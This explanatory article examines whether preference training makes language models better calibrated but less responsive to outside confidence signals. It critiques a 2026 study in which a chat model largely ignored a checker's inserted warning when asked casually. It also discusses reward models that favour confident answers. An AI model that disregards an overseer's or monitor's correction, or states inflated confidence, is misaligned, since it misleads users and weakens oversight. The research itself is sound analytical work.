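# Does preference training make language models better calibrated but less responsive to outside signals?

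## Confidence, calibration and post-training

Large language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so people who rely on them often want to know how likely an answer is to be right. The model can estimate this itself, or a developer can bring in an outside judgement, such as the result from a program that checks the model's work. The further training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant may affect both the model's estimates and its response to outside judgements, possibly in opposite directions.

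In *Resisting Correction*, Cataneo (2026) tested whether a language model's stated confidence responds to an outside signal. A small Meta model, Llama-3.2-3B, answered 500 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. A checker then added a line to the conversation giving the chance that the answer was right, such as 25%, and the user asked, "How confident are you?" Cataneo reported that the chat version had a lower calibration error than the raw version but almost ignored the inserted figure in ordinary conversation, and interpreted this as a trade-off caused by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

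Intrinsic calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy when it has no outside signal. If a well-calibrated model claims 70% confidence on a set of similar problems, about 70% of its answers are correct. An outside signal is any information in the prompt that bears on whether the answer is right, such as a checker's verdict, a piece of advice or a stated base rate. Responsiveness is how far the model's confidence moves when it receives such a signal.

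A model can have one of these abilities without the other. A model that solves 70% of such problems and writes "70%" every time, both before and after the checker's line, has perfect intrinsic calibration and zero responsiveness. A model that copies the checker's figure is as responsive as possible, but its confidence is exactly as good as the checker. A user probably wants neither. The model should keep its confidence unchanged if the checker is no better than a coin toss, and change it a lot if the checker almost never errs. Appropriate updating means changing confidence by the amount that the signal's reliability warrants, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

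### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate calibration with a hundred predictions at a confidence of 0.8: eighty of them should turn out correct. Perfect calibration requires the same match at every level of confidence $p$:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Nobody can verify this directly from a finite set of answers, because confidence varies continuously and few answers share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

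$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ the number in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ the share of those that are right and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ their average confidence.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, and we sort them into two bins, one for confidence up to 0.5 and one for anything above. Four answers fall in the lower bin, with an average confidence of 0.40. One of the four is right, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is |0.25 − 0.40| = 0.15. Six fall in the upper bin, with an average confidence of 0.90. Three of the six are right, so the gap is |0.50 − 0.90| = 0.40. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.30, which means confidence differs from accuracy by 30 percentage points on average. The model is overconfident in both bins,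 but the ECE doesn't show this because it uses absolute values.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is useless. If the same model had reported 40% confidence in each of its ten answers, four of which are right, its ECE would be zero. But its confidence would have no resolution, meaning it would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The formula also doesn't specify what counts as the model's confidence. There are two main candidates, and the first is token probability. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The token probability of an answer is the probability that the model assigns to the words of that answer. For a multiple-choice question, this can be as simple as the probability of the letter "B". Free text is harder to measure because "Paris" and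 "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. Companies also withhold these probabilities for many commercial models. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems by sampling ten answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and using the share of the most common answer as an estimate of its probability. They also showed the model one of its own answers, asked whether it was correct, and estimated the probability that the model would reply "True".

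Stated confidence is confidence that the model writes out, such as "80%". Researchers can ask for it together with the answer or in a second turn. They can also ask for a phrase instead of a number. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a list of phrases ranging from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and converted each phrase to a probability using a survey of 123 people.

A model generates a stated confidence such as "80%" as text, so it need not match the probability the model placed on its answer. The choice between these two measures can change how well calibrated a model appears. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Tian and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.140 for ChatGPT when they used sampled answer probabilities and 0.068 when they asked the model for one guess and a numerical confidence. A claim that a training method "improves calibration"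 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of confidence was measured.

### What each stage of training rewards

A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not yet post-trained. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which does not require helpful replies. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with further questions about Germany and Italy.

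Pretraining favours calibration because it pushes the model's token probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that this loss is lowest, in expectation, if and only if the model's probabilities equal the true ones. However, these are frequencies of text, and a popular misconception may appear in text more often than the truth.

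Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The loss is the same as before, but the data now consists of prompts paired with good responses. Developers apply the loss only to the responses so that the model doesn't learn to predict users' questions. SFT rewards the model for matching the examples closely, word by word, so if the examples all sound confident, the model also learns to sound confident.

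Preference training comes next in the classic recipe. Its raw material is judgments of which of two answers to a prompt is better. In the original method a developer first trains a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single score $r(x, y)$. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

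where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that a judge would prefer the first response. A lead of two points corresponds to a probability of about 88%. The language model then generates responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely.

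The reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a language model that chases its score without restraint can end up producing repetitive or nonsensical text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is most often the SFT model. With $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

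The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average amount by which the new model's log-probability for its own responses exceeds the old model's. A large $\beta$ keeps the new model close to the old one, while a small $\beta$ lets it move further away to increase reward.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives, and the solution makes plain what could happen to token probabilities:

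$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, and the reward model scores A one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$ the odds of A over B grow by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, from 1.5 to about 11, and A's probability rises to 92%. With $\beta = 2$ it rises only to 71%. If answers like A are in fact right 60% of the time, the starting model was calibrated and both of its successors are overconfident. Real training stops short of this optimum and real prompts have more than two possible answers, so the example shows a direction of pressure and no more than that. Tian and colleagues describe the same pressure in words: the objective encourages a model to put its probability on the most preferred answers instead of matching how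 often each possible answer occurs.

The drift penalty slows this sharpening, but only as part of limiting all drift from the starting model. The penalty is large for producing text to which the starting model gave very low probability, and fairly small for no longer producing an alternative. In the example, moving all the probability to A would add only $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$ to the divergence.

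Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but needs no separate reward model and no new responses generated during training. It trains the model directly on the preference pairs, so that the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. $\beta$ again controls how far the model can move from that starting point. The term "preference training" covers both methods.

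With either method, judges evaluate the whole response, so if it contains the words "I'm 90% sure", those words are part of what they liked or disliked. Neither loss has a term for whether the answer is right or whether the stated 90% matches how often the model is right. Correctness and calibration can affect training only through the judges' preferences.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on correctness instead of preferences, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running a program against tests. In its basic form, RLVR does not reward accurate confidence, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model's stated confidence was high or low.

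### The order varies, and so does the name

Developers combine these stages in many ways. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the classic pattern, with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, then reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's 2024 open recipe, used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, and finished with a small RLVR run on about 10,000 prompts. According to Lambert, some 2026 recipes train several specialist models and then distil them into one.

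The order can also be reversed. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that starts with SFT, moves to RLVR on reasoning and coding, and ends with RLHF. They put RLHF last because a judge's opinion of open-ended text is easier to game than a test suite, and the model then spends less time training on that reward. They also note that this order doesn't protect earlier gains, since every stage updates the same parameters. Each stage can therefore undo the calibration left by the one before it.

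In the strict sense, RLHF is the one of these stages that trains a reward model on human preferences and then applies reinforcement learning against it. In practice, Lambert writes, the name "has become synonymous with multiple overlapping approaches". For example, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) uses the name more broadly, counting SFT as the first of three steps of RLHF, though it classes DPO as "RL-free".

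The model in Cataneo's trials, the 3B chat version of Llama 3.2, illustrates the confusion. Cataneo labels it "RLHF fine-tuned". In the model card for *Llama 3.2 1B*, which also covers the 3B version, Meta writes that the tuned versions use SFT and RLHF, but further down it describes several rounds of training, each made up of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that rejection sampling means drawing typically 10 to 30 responses to a prompt and using a reward model to pick the best, which then becomes SFT data. Preferences therefore influence the model even through SFT, which supposedly only teaches imitation. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of the field, even contrasts Llama 3 with the model families that employ RLHF, because Llama 3 uses DPO.

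The label matters because people draw causal conclusions from it. A comparison between a base model and its chat version measures the combined effect of everything that changed between the two, including the example answers, the chat format, the preference pairs and the number of rounds. If the chat version is better calibrated or less responsive, the comparison shows an effect of post-training as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, let alone of reinforcement learning in the narrow sense, which, by Meta's account of the rounds, may have played no part.

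A cleaner comparison is between the same model just before and just after the preference stage. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this with two pairs of openly available models, comparing an SFT version of Llama-3-8B with its PPO successor and Tulu-2-7B with its DPO successor. Outsiders can't separate the training stages in Llama-3.2-3B, the model that gave rise to the trade-off claim, because Meta lists pretrained and instruction-tuned versions but no full-precision checkpoint in between.

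## The 2026 study that reported the trade-off

Cataneo starts from the practical worry that a checker's verdict only helps if it reaches the user. The paper opens with a hypothetical clinical assistant that prescribes amoxicillin for pneumonia. A medical database then inserts an alert that the patient is allergic to penicillin and that confidence in amoxicillin being safe is 5%. If a doctor then asks the assistant how sure it is, it should give a low figure.

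The experiment uses school mathematics rather than a clinical setting. Two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, the base model and the post-trained one that Meta calls Instruct, answered the same 500 GSM8K problems. Cataneo recorded the token probabilities of each answer, then gave the model a confidence figure, or "hint", and asked it to state its confidence. The hint was low (25%), medium (the paper gives no value) or high (95%). The paper doesn't describe a real checker that produced these figures, so they apparently carried no information about which answers were right.

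The request for a confidence came in four forms, which the paper gives only as fragments:

- a command ("You MUST report X%")
- an instruction to explain the figure and then report it
- an instruction to choose the lower of two values
- a natural query ("How confident are you?")

Cataneo's main table covers hints below 50%. Bias is the average response minus the average hint, in percentage points. Spearman's rank correlation between hint and response, ρ, is 1 when a higher hint always comes with a higher response, and close to 0 when responses tend neither to rise nor to fall as hints rise.

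| Model | Prompt | Average hint | Average response | Bias | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Command | 27% | 27% | −0.1 | 1.000 |
| Base | Explain, then report | 27% | 27% | −0.0 | 0.998 |
| Base | Choose the lower value | 27% | 90% | +62 | 0.022 |
| Instruct | Command | 25% | 25% | +0.0 | 0.926 |
| Instruct | Choose the lower value | 25% | 25% | +0.0 | 0.954 |
| Instruct | Explain, then report | 25% | 42% | +16.8 | 0.528 |
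| Instruct | Natural query | 25% | 65% | +40.0 | 0.036 |
| Instruct | Mean of the four prompts | — | — | +14.2 | — |
| Instruct | All responses pooled | 25% | 39% | +13.9 | 0.448 |

When commanded to, the Instruct model reported the 25% it was given. When the user only asked how confident it was, it answered 65% on average, and its answers were almost unrelated to the hint. It was still better calibrated than the base model, with an ECE of 0.28 against 0.65. Cataneo interprets this improvement as one that "comes at the cost of" responsiveness in conversation.

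The best argument for this reading comes from the Instruct model alone. A model might fail to report a low hint because it can't process the number, or because it can process the number but doesn't report it. The command prompt seems to rule out the first explanation, since the weights, problems and hints are the same in both conditions and only the request differs. Chance can't explain the gap either. With 500 independent responses, a ρ of 0.036 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so it is far below the 0.926 measured under the command prompt. An engineer who tested a monitor only with direct commands might conclude that the model passes warnings on, and then deploy it in conversations where it doesn't.

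Cataneo explains the gap with two competing habits that RLHF supposedly instils. One is to be helpful and confident, and the other is to follow explicit instructions. In this account, an order triggers the instruction-following habit, while a casual question leaves the confident one dominant. Cataneo distinguishes this from sycophancy, the tendency of models to tailor their answers to a user's views, because the model complies with orders but resists casual questions. Cataneo proposes delivering corrections through system prompts or structured formats, and suggests testing whether a label such as "This is a safety correction" would be enough.

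The contrast between 0.926 and 0.036 is good evidence that wording matters a great deal for this model, even if the model may only need to copy a number to obey the command. The contrast alone can't show that post-training caused this sensitivity. We also need to know how the base model responds to the same natural query.

### The missing comparison

The claim depends on four cases, each model with a command and each with a natural query, but the table omits the base model with the natural query. If the base model's ρ in that case was 0.05, both models would follow the hint when given a command and ignore it when given a natural query, so post-training would not have reduced responsiveness. If it was 1.00, post-training removed almost all responsiveness to the hint under the natural query.

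Cataneo gives a value for the fourth case, the base model in natural conversation, only in a two-panel figure. The legend lists "Base" with ρ = 1.00 in the panel for commands and "Base (Baseline)" with ρ = 1.00 in the panel for natural conversation, and Cataneo writes in the caption that the base model "maintains compliance". The second value could be a measured result that Cataneo left out of the table. But the word "Baseline" and the identical value also fit a line copied from the command panel for reference. In the abstract, Cataneo claims high controllability for base models only "in direct tasks", which fits a copied line slightly better.

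The measurement might be missing because a base model may not answer "How confident are you?" with a number. Cataneo describes base models as "unusable for chat" but doesn't say whether this model's replies to the natural query were usable.

We also can't assume that the base model would have followed the hint, because it failed to do so under at least one prompt that Cataneo reports. When told to choose the lower value, it answered 90% on average after hints averaging 27%, with a ρ of 0.022. It was as unresponsive as the Instruct model in conversation, and its bias was larger. Cataneo doesn't report the value that competed with the hint, though an average of 90% would fit a model that usually picked the higher one. In the caption of another figure, Cataneo nonetheless describes the base model as highly controllable "across strategies".

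Across the three prompts with results for both models, the Instruct model did better on average. Its ρ averages 0.80, against 0.67 for the base model, and its bias averages about +6 points, against +21. These averages depend heavily on the lower-value prompt. The base model did slightly better under command and much better when asked to explain the figure first (ρ of 0.998 against 0.528). So post-training seems to have helped with one prompt and hurt with another, and the table lacks the comparison needed to tell which it does in conversation.

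### What went into the numbers

It isn't clear how Cataneo calculated ρ. The table covers only low hints, which the method sets at 25%, and a rank correlation is undefined if every hint is the same. Cataneo must therefore have used hints that varied around 25% or included the medium and high ones. The average hint of 27% in the base model's rows suggests that the hints varied somewhat and that the two models received different sets. But the two-panel figure shows the same values of ρ beside an axis that runs from 0 to 1, which suggests that Cataneo used the full range of hints.

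The difference matters for the main result. If ρ covers hints from 25% to 95%, a value of 0.036 means the Instruct model gave much the same answer whether the hint was low or high. If it covers only hints in the twenties, the model might have responded strongly to low hints as a group and only failed to distinguish 24% from 27%.

A measurement without any hint would settle part of this, but Cataneo's procedure doesn't include one, so there is no baseline for the average response of 65%. The model could have moved 30 points towards the hint from 95%, or it could have claimed 65% anyway.

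The bias has a related weakness, since it measures distance from the hint rather than from the truth. Cataneo calls the +40 points overconfidence, but Meta reports that the Instruct model solves 77.7% of GSM8K problems when the prompt includes eight worked examples. If its accuracy in these trials was anywhere near that, 65% was a better estimate than 25%.

The number of responses behind each row is also missing. If all four Instruct prompts had produced the same number of usable responses, the mean of their four biases would equal the pooled bias. The mean is 14.2 and the pooled bias is 13.9, so the counts must have differed. They may have differed because some replies contained no number, which is more likely after a casual question than after an order to report a percentage.

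A more basic problem with the calibration half of the claim is that Cataneo doesn't specify which confidence measure was used to calculate the ECE. The procedure yields token probabilities before the hint and stated confidence after it. Stated confidence after a hint can't measure intrinsic calibration. If a base model copied a 95% hint onto answers that were right 30% of the time, the hint would cause an ECE of 0.65. Token probabilities avoid this problem, but they may be only weakly related to the confidence the model states to a user. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), the rank correlation between stated and token-based confidence was 0.22 in base models and 0.04 in instruction-tuned ones.

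Cataneo's calibration plots raise further doubts. The base model's ECE is 0.65 in the text but 0.67 in the plot. The scale showing the number of answers per bin goes up to about 500 for the base model and 350 for Instruct. If each plot contains 500 answers, nearly all of the base model's answers and roughly 70% of the Instruct model's fell into a single bin. When all answers are in one bin, the ECE is the gap between average confidence and accuracy. A rise in accuracy alone could therefore have lowered the ECE, but Cataneo doesn't report either model's accuracy.

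Another result supports the argument that small models need outside monitors. For the base model, Cataneo found a correlation of only r = 0.035 between token probability and correctness (p = 0.114) and concluded that the probabilities contain no useful signal. The reported sample size is 2,000, but the experiment used 500 problems. Since there were four prompts, each answer may have been counted four times. Repeating every answer leaves the correlation unchanged but makes it look more precise. With 500 independent answers, the same r would give a p-value of about 0.43 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.12.

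The correlation is weak on either count, so duplication would affect the precision more than the conclusion. A bigger limitation is that Cataneo tested only one kind of token probability, and only in the base model. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of multi-turn question answering, found that a model's probability of calling its own answer "True" was good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Cataneo's result doesn't rule out a usable signal like this in the Instruct model.

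### The training behind the Instruct model

Cataneo attributes both differences between the models to RLHF, a loose label for the mix of training stages that produced the Instruct model. Meta trained that model with a recipe similar to the one for Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the Llama 3.1 recipe in detail, but mostly for a model with 405 billion parameters, so some specifics may not apply to the 3B version.

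The larger model went through six rounds. In each one, Meta collected new preference judgments, generated new examples with its latest models, and ran SFT followed by DPO. Meta's researchers also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Some of the SFT examples in later rounds came from models that had already had preference training, which makes the two stages even harder to separate.

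Several parts of the recipe could have produced Cataneo's results without the competing habits. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, for mathematics, Meta generated step-by-step solutions and filtered them by whether the final answer was correct. This probably raises accuracy on problems like those in GSM8K. Meta also found factual questions that the model kept getting wrong and trained it to decline them, so that it would "know what it knows". This is close to training calibration directly, and it has little to do with which answer a judge prefers.

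Preference training may also have made the models better at following commands. Annotators wrote system prompts for Llama 3, talked with the models and judged how consistently the models followed those prompts. Meta then used the judgments in reward modelling, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO. If the 3B model had similar training, preference training might explain both its good results when given commands and its poor results in conversation.

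Cataneo suggests that natural questions were unfamiliar to the model because its training consisted of imperative instructions. This part of the explanation fits this recipe badly, because the model was trained on conversations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports an average of 3.8 turns per dialogue in the preference data and 4.7 per example in the SFT data. Many of those turns may have been orders, though, and few are likely to have asked about confidence after a warning.

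As part of this recipe, Llama 3 also learned to call tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter and to use what they return. Its chat format can send messages to and from different places within a single turn, so a warning in a tool message might have more effect than the same words in a user's message. Cataneo doesn't specify where in the conversation the hint appeared, or whether the prompts used the model's chat template, the special markers that separate the turns. The template may also affect confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats it as a separate variable, comparing a base model, an instruction-tuned model without the template, and the same instruction-tuned model with it.

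Even the base model is unusual. Meta pruned it, removing part of the network, and then trained it to match the token probabilities of the larger Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its calibration therefore partly reflects theirs, and a base model trained only on text might behave differently.

### One pair of models

All of Cataneo's evidence comes from one base model and its Instruct version. Two models can't establish that gains in calibration cause losses in responsiveness, as a trade-off requires, because two unrelated changes could produce the same result. A convincing case would need several models, or several strengths of the same training, with the two measures moving in opposite directions each time.

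A single independent researcher wrote the paper, which gives no confidence intervals, full prompts, or link to code or data. Outsiders therefore can't fill in the missing row or check how Cataneo computed ρ, though this doesn't mean the results are wrong. No replication, revised version or public code seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

The nearest parallel is *Not One Belief*, which tested how confidence changes when a user repeats a question, agrees with the model or contradicts it. Stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it followed the number of turns rather than the evidence. This is some evidence that stated confidence responds poorly to what happens in a conversation. It doesn't show the cause, and a user's contradiction is a different kind of signal from a checker's percentage.

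*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that post-training generally improves calibration. It compared matched base and instruction-tuned models from three families on three reasoning benchmarks, and found that instruction tuning made the models more confident without a corresponding gain in accuracy.

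## Whether preference training improves a model's own calibration

In Cataneo's experiment, the post-trained model was better calibrated than the base model, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.28 against 0.65. But ECE can fall that much without any change in the confidence a model assigns to its answers. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer, so that its ECE is the gap between 0.90 and its accuracy. If it solves 25% of the problems, its ECE is 0.65. If more training raises its accuracy to 62% and its confidence stays at 90%, its ECE falls to 0.28.

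These two accuracies are hypothetical, chosen to match the published figures. Cataneo doesn't report the real ones, but the ECEs put some limits on them. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model that is overconfident in every bin can't have an accuracy above 1 minus its ECE, which is 35% for the base model and 72% for the Instruct model. Meta's figure for the Instruct model, 77.7%, is higher, so either the model did worse in Cataneo's trials or it was underconfident about some of its answers. If both models were overconfident in every bin, the fall in ECE equals the rise in accuracy minus any rise in average confidence, and higher accuracy could explain the whole fall.

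Leng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained an SFT version of Llama3-8B further with PPO. They asked the model, before and after PPO, to solve GSM8K problems step by step and state its confidence. ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257, or 18 percentage points, while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, or 19 points. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which gives 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. On that assumption, ECE fell because the model solved more problems, even though it became slightly more confident.

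This is still an improvement on these problems, since a user who reads "99%" is now misled less often, but the gain doesn't carry over to harder ones. A model that always reports 90% goes back to an ECE of 0.65 on any set of problems where it solves only a quarter.

Higher accuracy doesn't always lower ECE in this way. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) compared the two across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large public test collection, and found no noticeable correlation. It tested Anthropic's pretrained models, which were mostly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The artefact appears when a model's confidence stays near one value whatever the question.

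### Separating calibration from accuracy

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. With $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Unlike ECE, the Brier score penalizes confidence that is calibrated but uninformative. Someone who answers every yes-or-no question by flipping a coin and reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE, as Tian and colleagues point out, but a Brier score of 0.25.

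If all answers in a bin have the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{acc}\,(1-\mathrm{acc})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The term $\mathrm{acc}$ without a subscript is the accuracy over all answers. Reliability is a squared version of ECE, so a high value is bad despite the name (it is unrelated to the reliability of an outside signal). Resolution measures how much accuracy in each bin differs from overall accuracy, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and peaks at 0.25, when half the answers are right.

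Of the ten answers used earlier to illustrate ECE, four had a confidence of 0.40, with one right, and six had a confidence of 0.90, with three right. Reliability is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.6 × 0.40² = 0.105. Overall accuracy is 0.40, so resolution is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.015, and uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The Brier score is 0.105 − 0.015 + 0.24 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.24 the model would have scored by reporting 40% for every answer.

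A model's Brier score can improve simply because its accuracy rises. If a model always reports 90% confidence, its score falls from 0.61 to 0.31 as its accuracy goes from 25% to 62%. Resolution, the component of the score that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is zero in both cases.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the same ability to separate right from wrong without using bins. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The ten answers contain 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, lower in 3 and equal in 12, so the AUROC is (9 + 12/2)/24 = 0.625. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving them all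 would not change the AUROC. Leng and colleagues use "AUC" to mean AUROC, but Tian and colleagues use it for the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, an area that rises with accuracy.

ECE also depends on how answers are binned. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. If half the answers in a bin have 62% confidence and are right 52% of the time, and the other half have 68% confidence and are right 78% of the time, the bin shows no gap. Small bins can inflate ECE because chance alone creates gaps. If a model reports 70% confidence on 500 answers that each have a 70% chance of being right, sorting them at random into ten bins of 50 gives an average ECE of about 0.05. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers into ten bins, which avoids nearly empty ones. Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average squared error, so their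 values may not be comparable with those in other papers.

Temperature scaling is a repair that also works as a diagnosis. It replaces the probability $p_i$ of each possible answer with

$$\tilde{p}_i \propto p_i^{1/T}$$

and uses a single temperature $T$ for every question, which researchers fit on questions with known answers. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. With two options at 92% and 8%, a temperature of 2.5 brings the larger one down to 73%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does too. If one temperature repairs a model's calibration, its probabilities were too extreme by a consistent amount, but the information in them survived.

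### Early evidence from token probabilities

Tian and colleagues credit OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plots calibration before and after RLHF, with raising the question of whether RLHF harms calibration. Kadavath and colleagues had looked at this briefly in 2022. They measured the calibration of token probabilities on three sets of questions, using a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, but using a temperature of 2.5 for all three sets largely fixed it.

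They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive RL might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. They also noted a similar result in earlier work on gender bias, where RLHF models' bias scores resembled those of an ordinary language model at a lower temperature. Both results suggest that this RLHF training mostly exaggerated the pretrained model's existing preferences among answers.

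Tian and colleagues also found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's token probabilities. Their main result concerns the confidence a model states with its answer. When GPT-4 gave a single guess, its stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than sampled answer probabilities on trivia (0.024 against 0.078), on science questions (0.201 against 0.219) and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions (0.350 against 0.445). ChatGPT showed the same pattern. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses, with a probability for each, lowered the ECE on science questions to 0.056.

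The advantage of stated confidence over sampled probabilities varied between models. On science questions, Claude 1's stated confidence was less well calibrated than its sampled probabilities, with an ECE of 0.265 against 0.216. On trivia, using Llama-2-70B-Chat's stated confidence lowered the ECE from 0.151 to 0.071 but raised the Brier score after temperature scaling from 0.156 to 0.186. Llama's stated confidence was closer to its average accuracy but distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

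These results show that stated confidence was often the better of two measures in models that had already gone through RLHF. People sometimes cite them as evidence that RLHF improves stated confidence, but they can't show that because the comparison included no models without RLHF.

### Why maximizing reward sharpens probabilities

The optimum of the RLHF objective, given earlier, multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Taking logarithms and comparing two answers A and B to the same prompt gives

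$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

Preference training adds the difference in reward, divided by $\beta$, to the starting model's log-odds. Bayes' rule also adds independent evidence to log-odds, so the change would be justified if the added term matched the evidence that the judges' preference provides.

With a reward gap of one point, the reward model predicts that a judge would choose A about 73% of the time. Suppose, generously, that judges are right that often. One judge's vote for A should then multiply the odds that A is right by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, which is what $\beta = 1$ does. A $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, as if ten independent judges had all voted for A. That would raise a probability of 60% to above 99.99%. Developers use $\beta$ to limit drift from the starting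 model, so there's no reason for it to match the amount of evidence in a preference.

A perfectly accurate reward doesn't remove the pressure. Suppose a model can't tell apart a hundred questions, and answer A is right for 60 of them and B for 40. If the model answers A with probability $q$ and earns one point for each right answer, its expected reward per question is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

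This is highest at $q = 1$, so the best policy is to answer A with complete certainty, which is overconfident because A is right only 60% of the time. Under the loss used in pretraining and SFT, the expected penalty is $-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest at the calibrated probability, $q = 0.6$.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) describe in *Know When You're Wrong* how training pushes the probability of a response close to 1. Each update raises the probability of responses that earned above-average reward, even if only slightly above, and these small increases compound over many updates. They also argue that DPO can make an answer's absolute probability extreme because its loss constrains only relative probabilities.

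The formula also suggests why a single temperature could repair the calibration of Anthropic's model. If the judges tended to prefer answers to which the starting model already gave high probability, so that the reward was $c\,\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ plus a constant, the optimum would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+c/\beta}$. A temperature of $1 + c/\beta$ would then restore the original probabilities, and a temperature of 2.5 corresponds to $c/\beta = 1.5$. If judges instead reward length or a confident tone, the distortion differs from answer to answer and a single temperature can't remove it. Real training never reaches the optimum, so this is only a plausible account of the 2022 result.

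### Reward models prefer confident answers

The argument about sharpening applies to token probabilities. Preference training can also change stated confidence directly, if the reward model gives higher rewards to some confidence scores than to others. Leng and colleagues tested this with RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They gave the reward model instructions for interpreting confidence scores, then added a line to each response with a random score from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low confidence. They tested several reward models, including ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, and also Tulu-2-DPO-7B, since a DPO model implicitly assigns a reward to every response.

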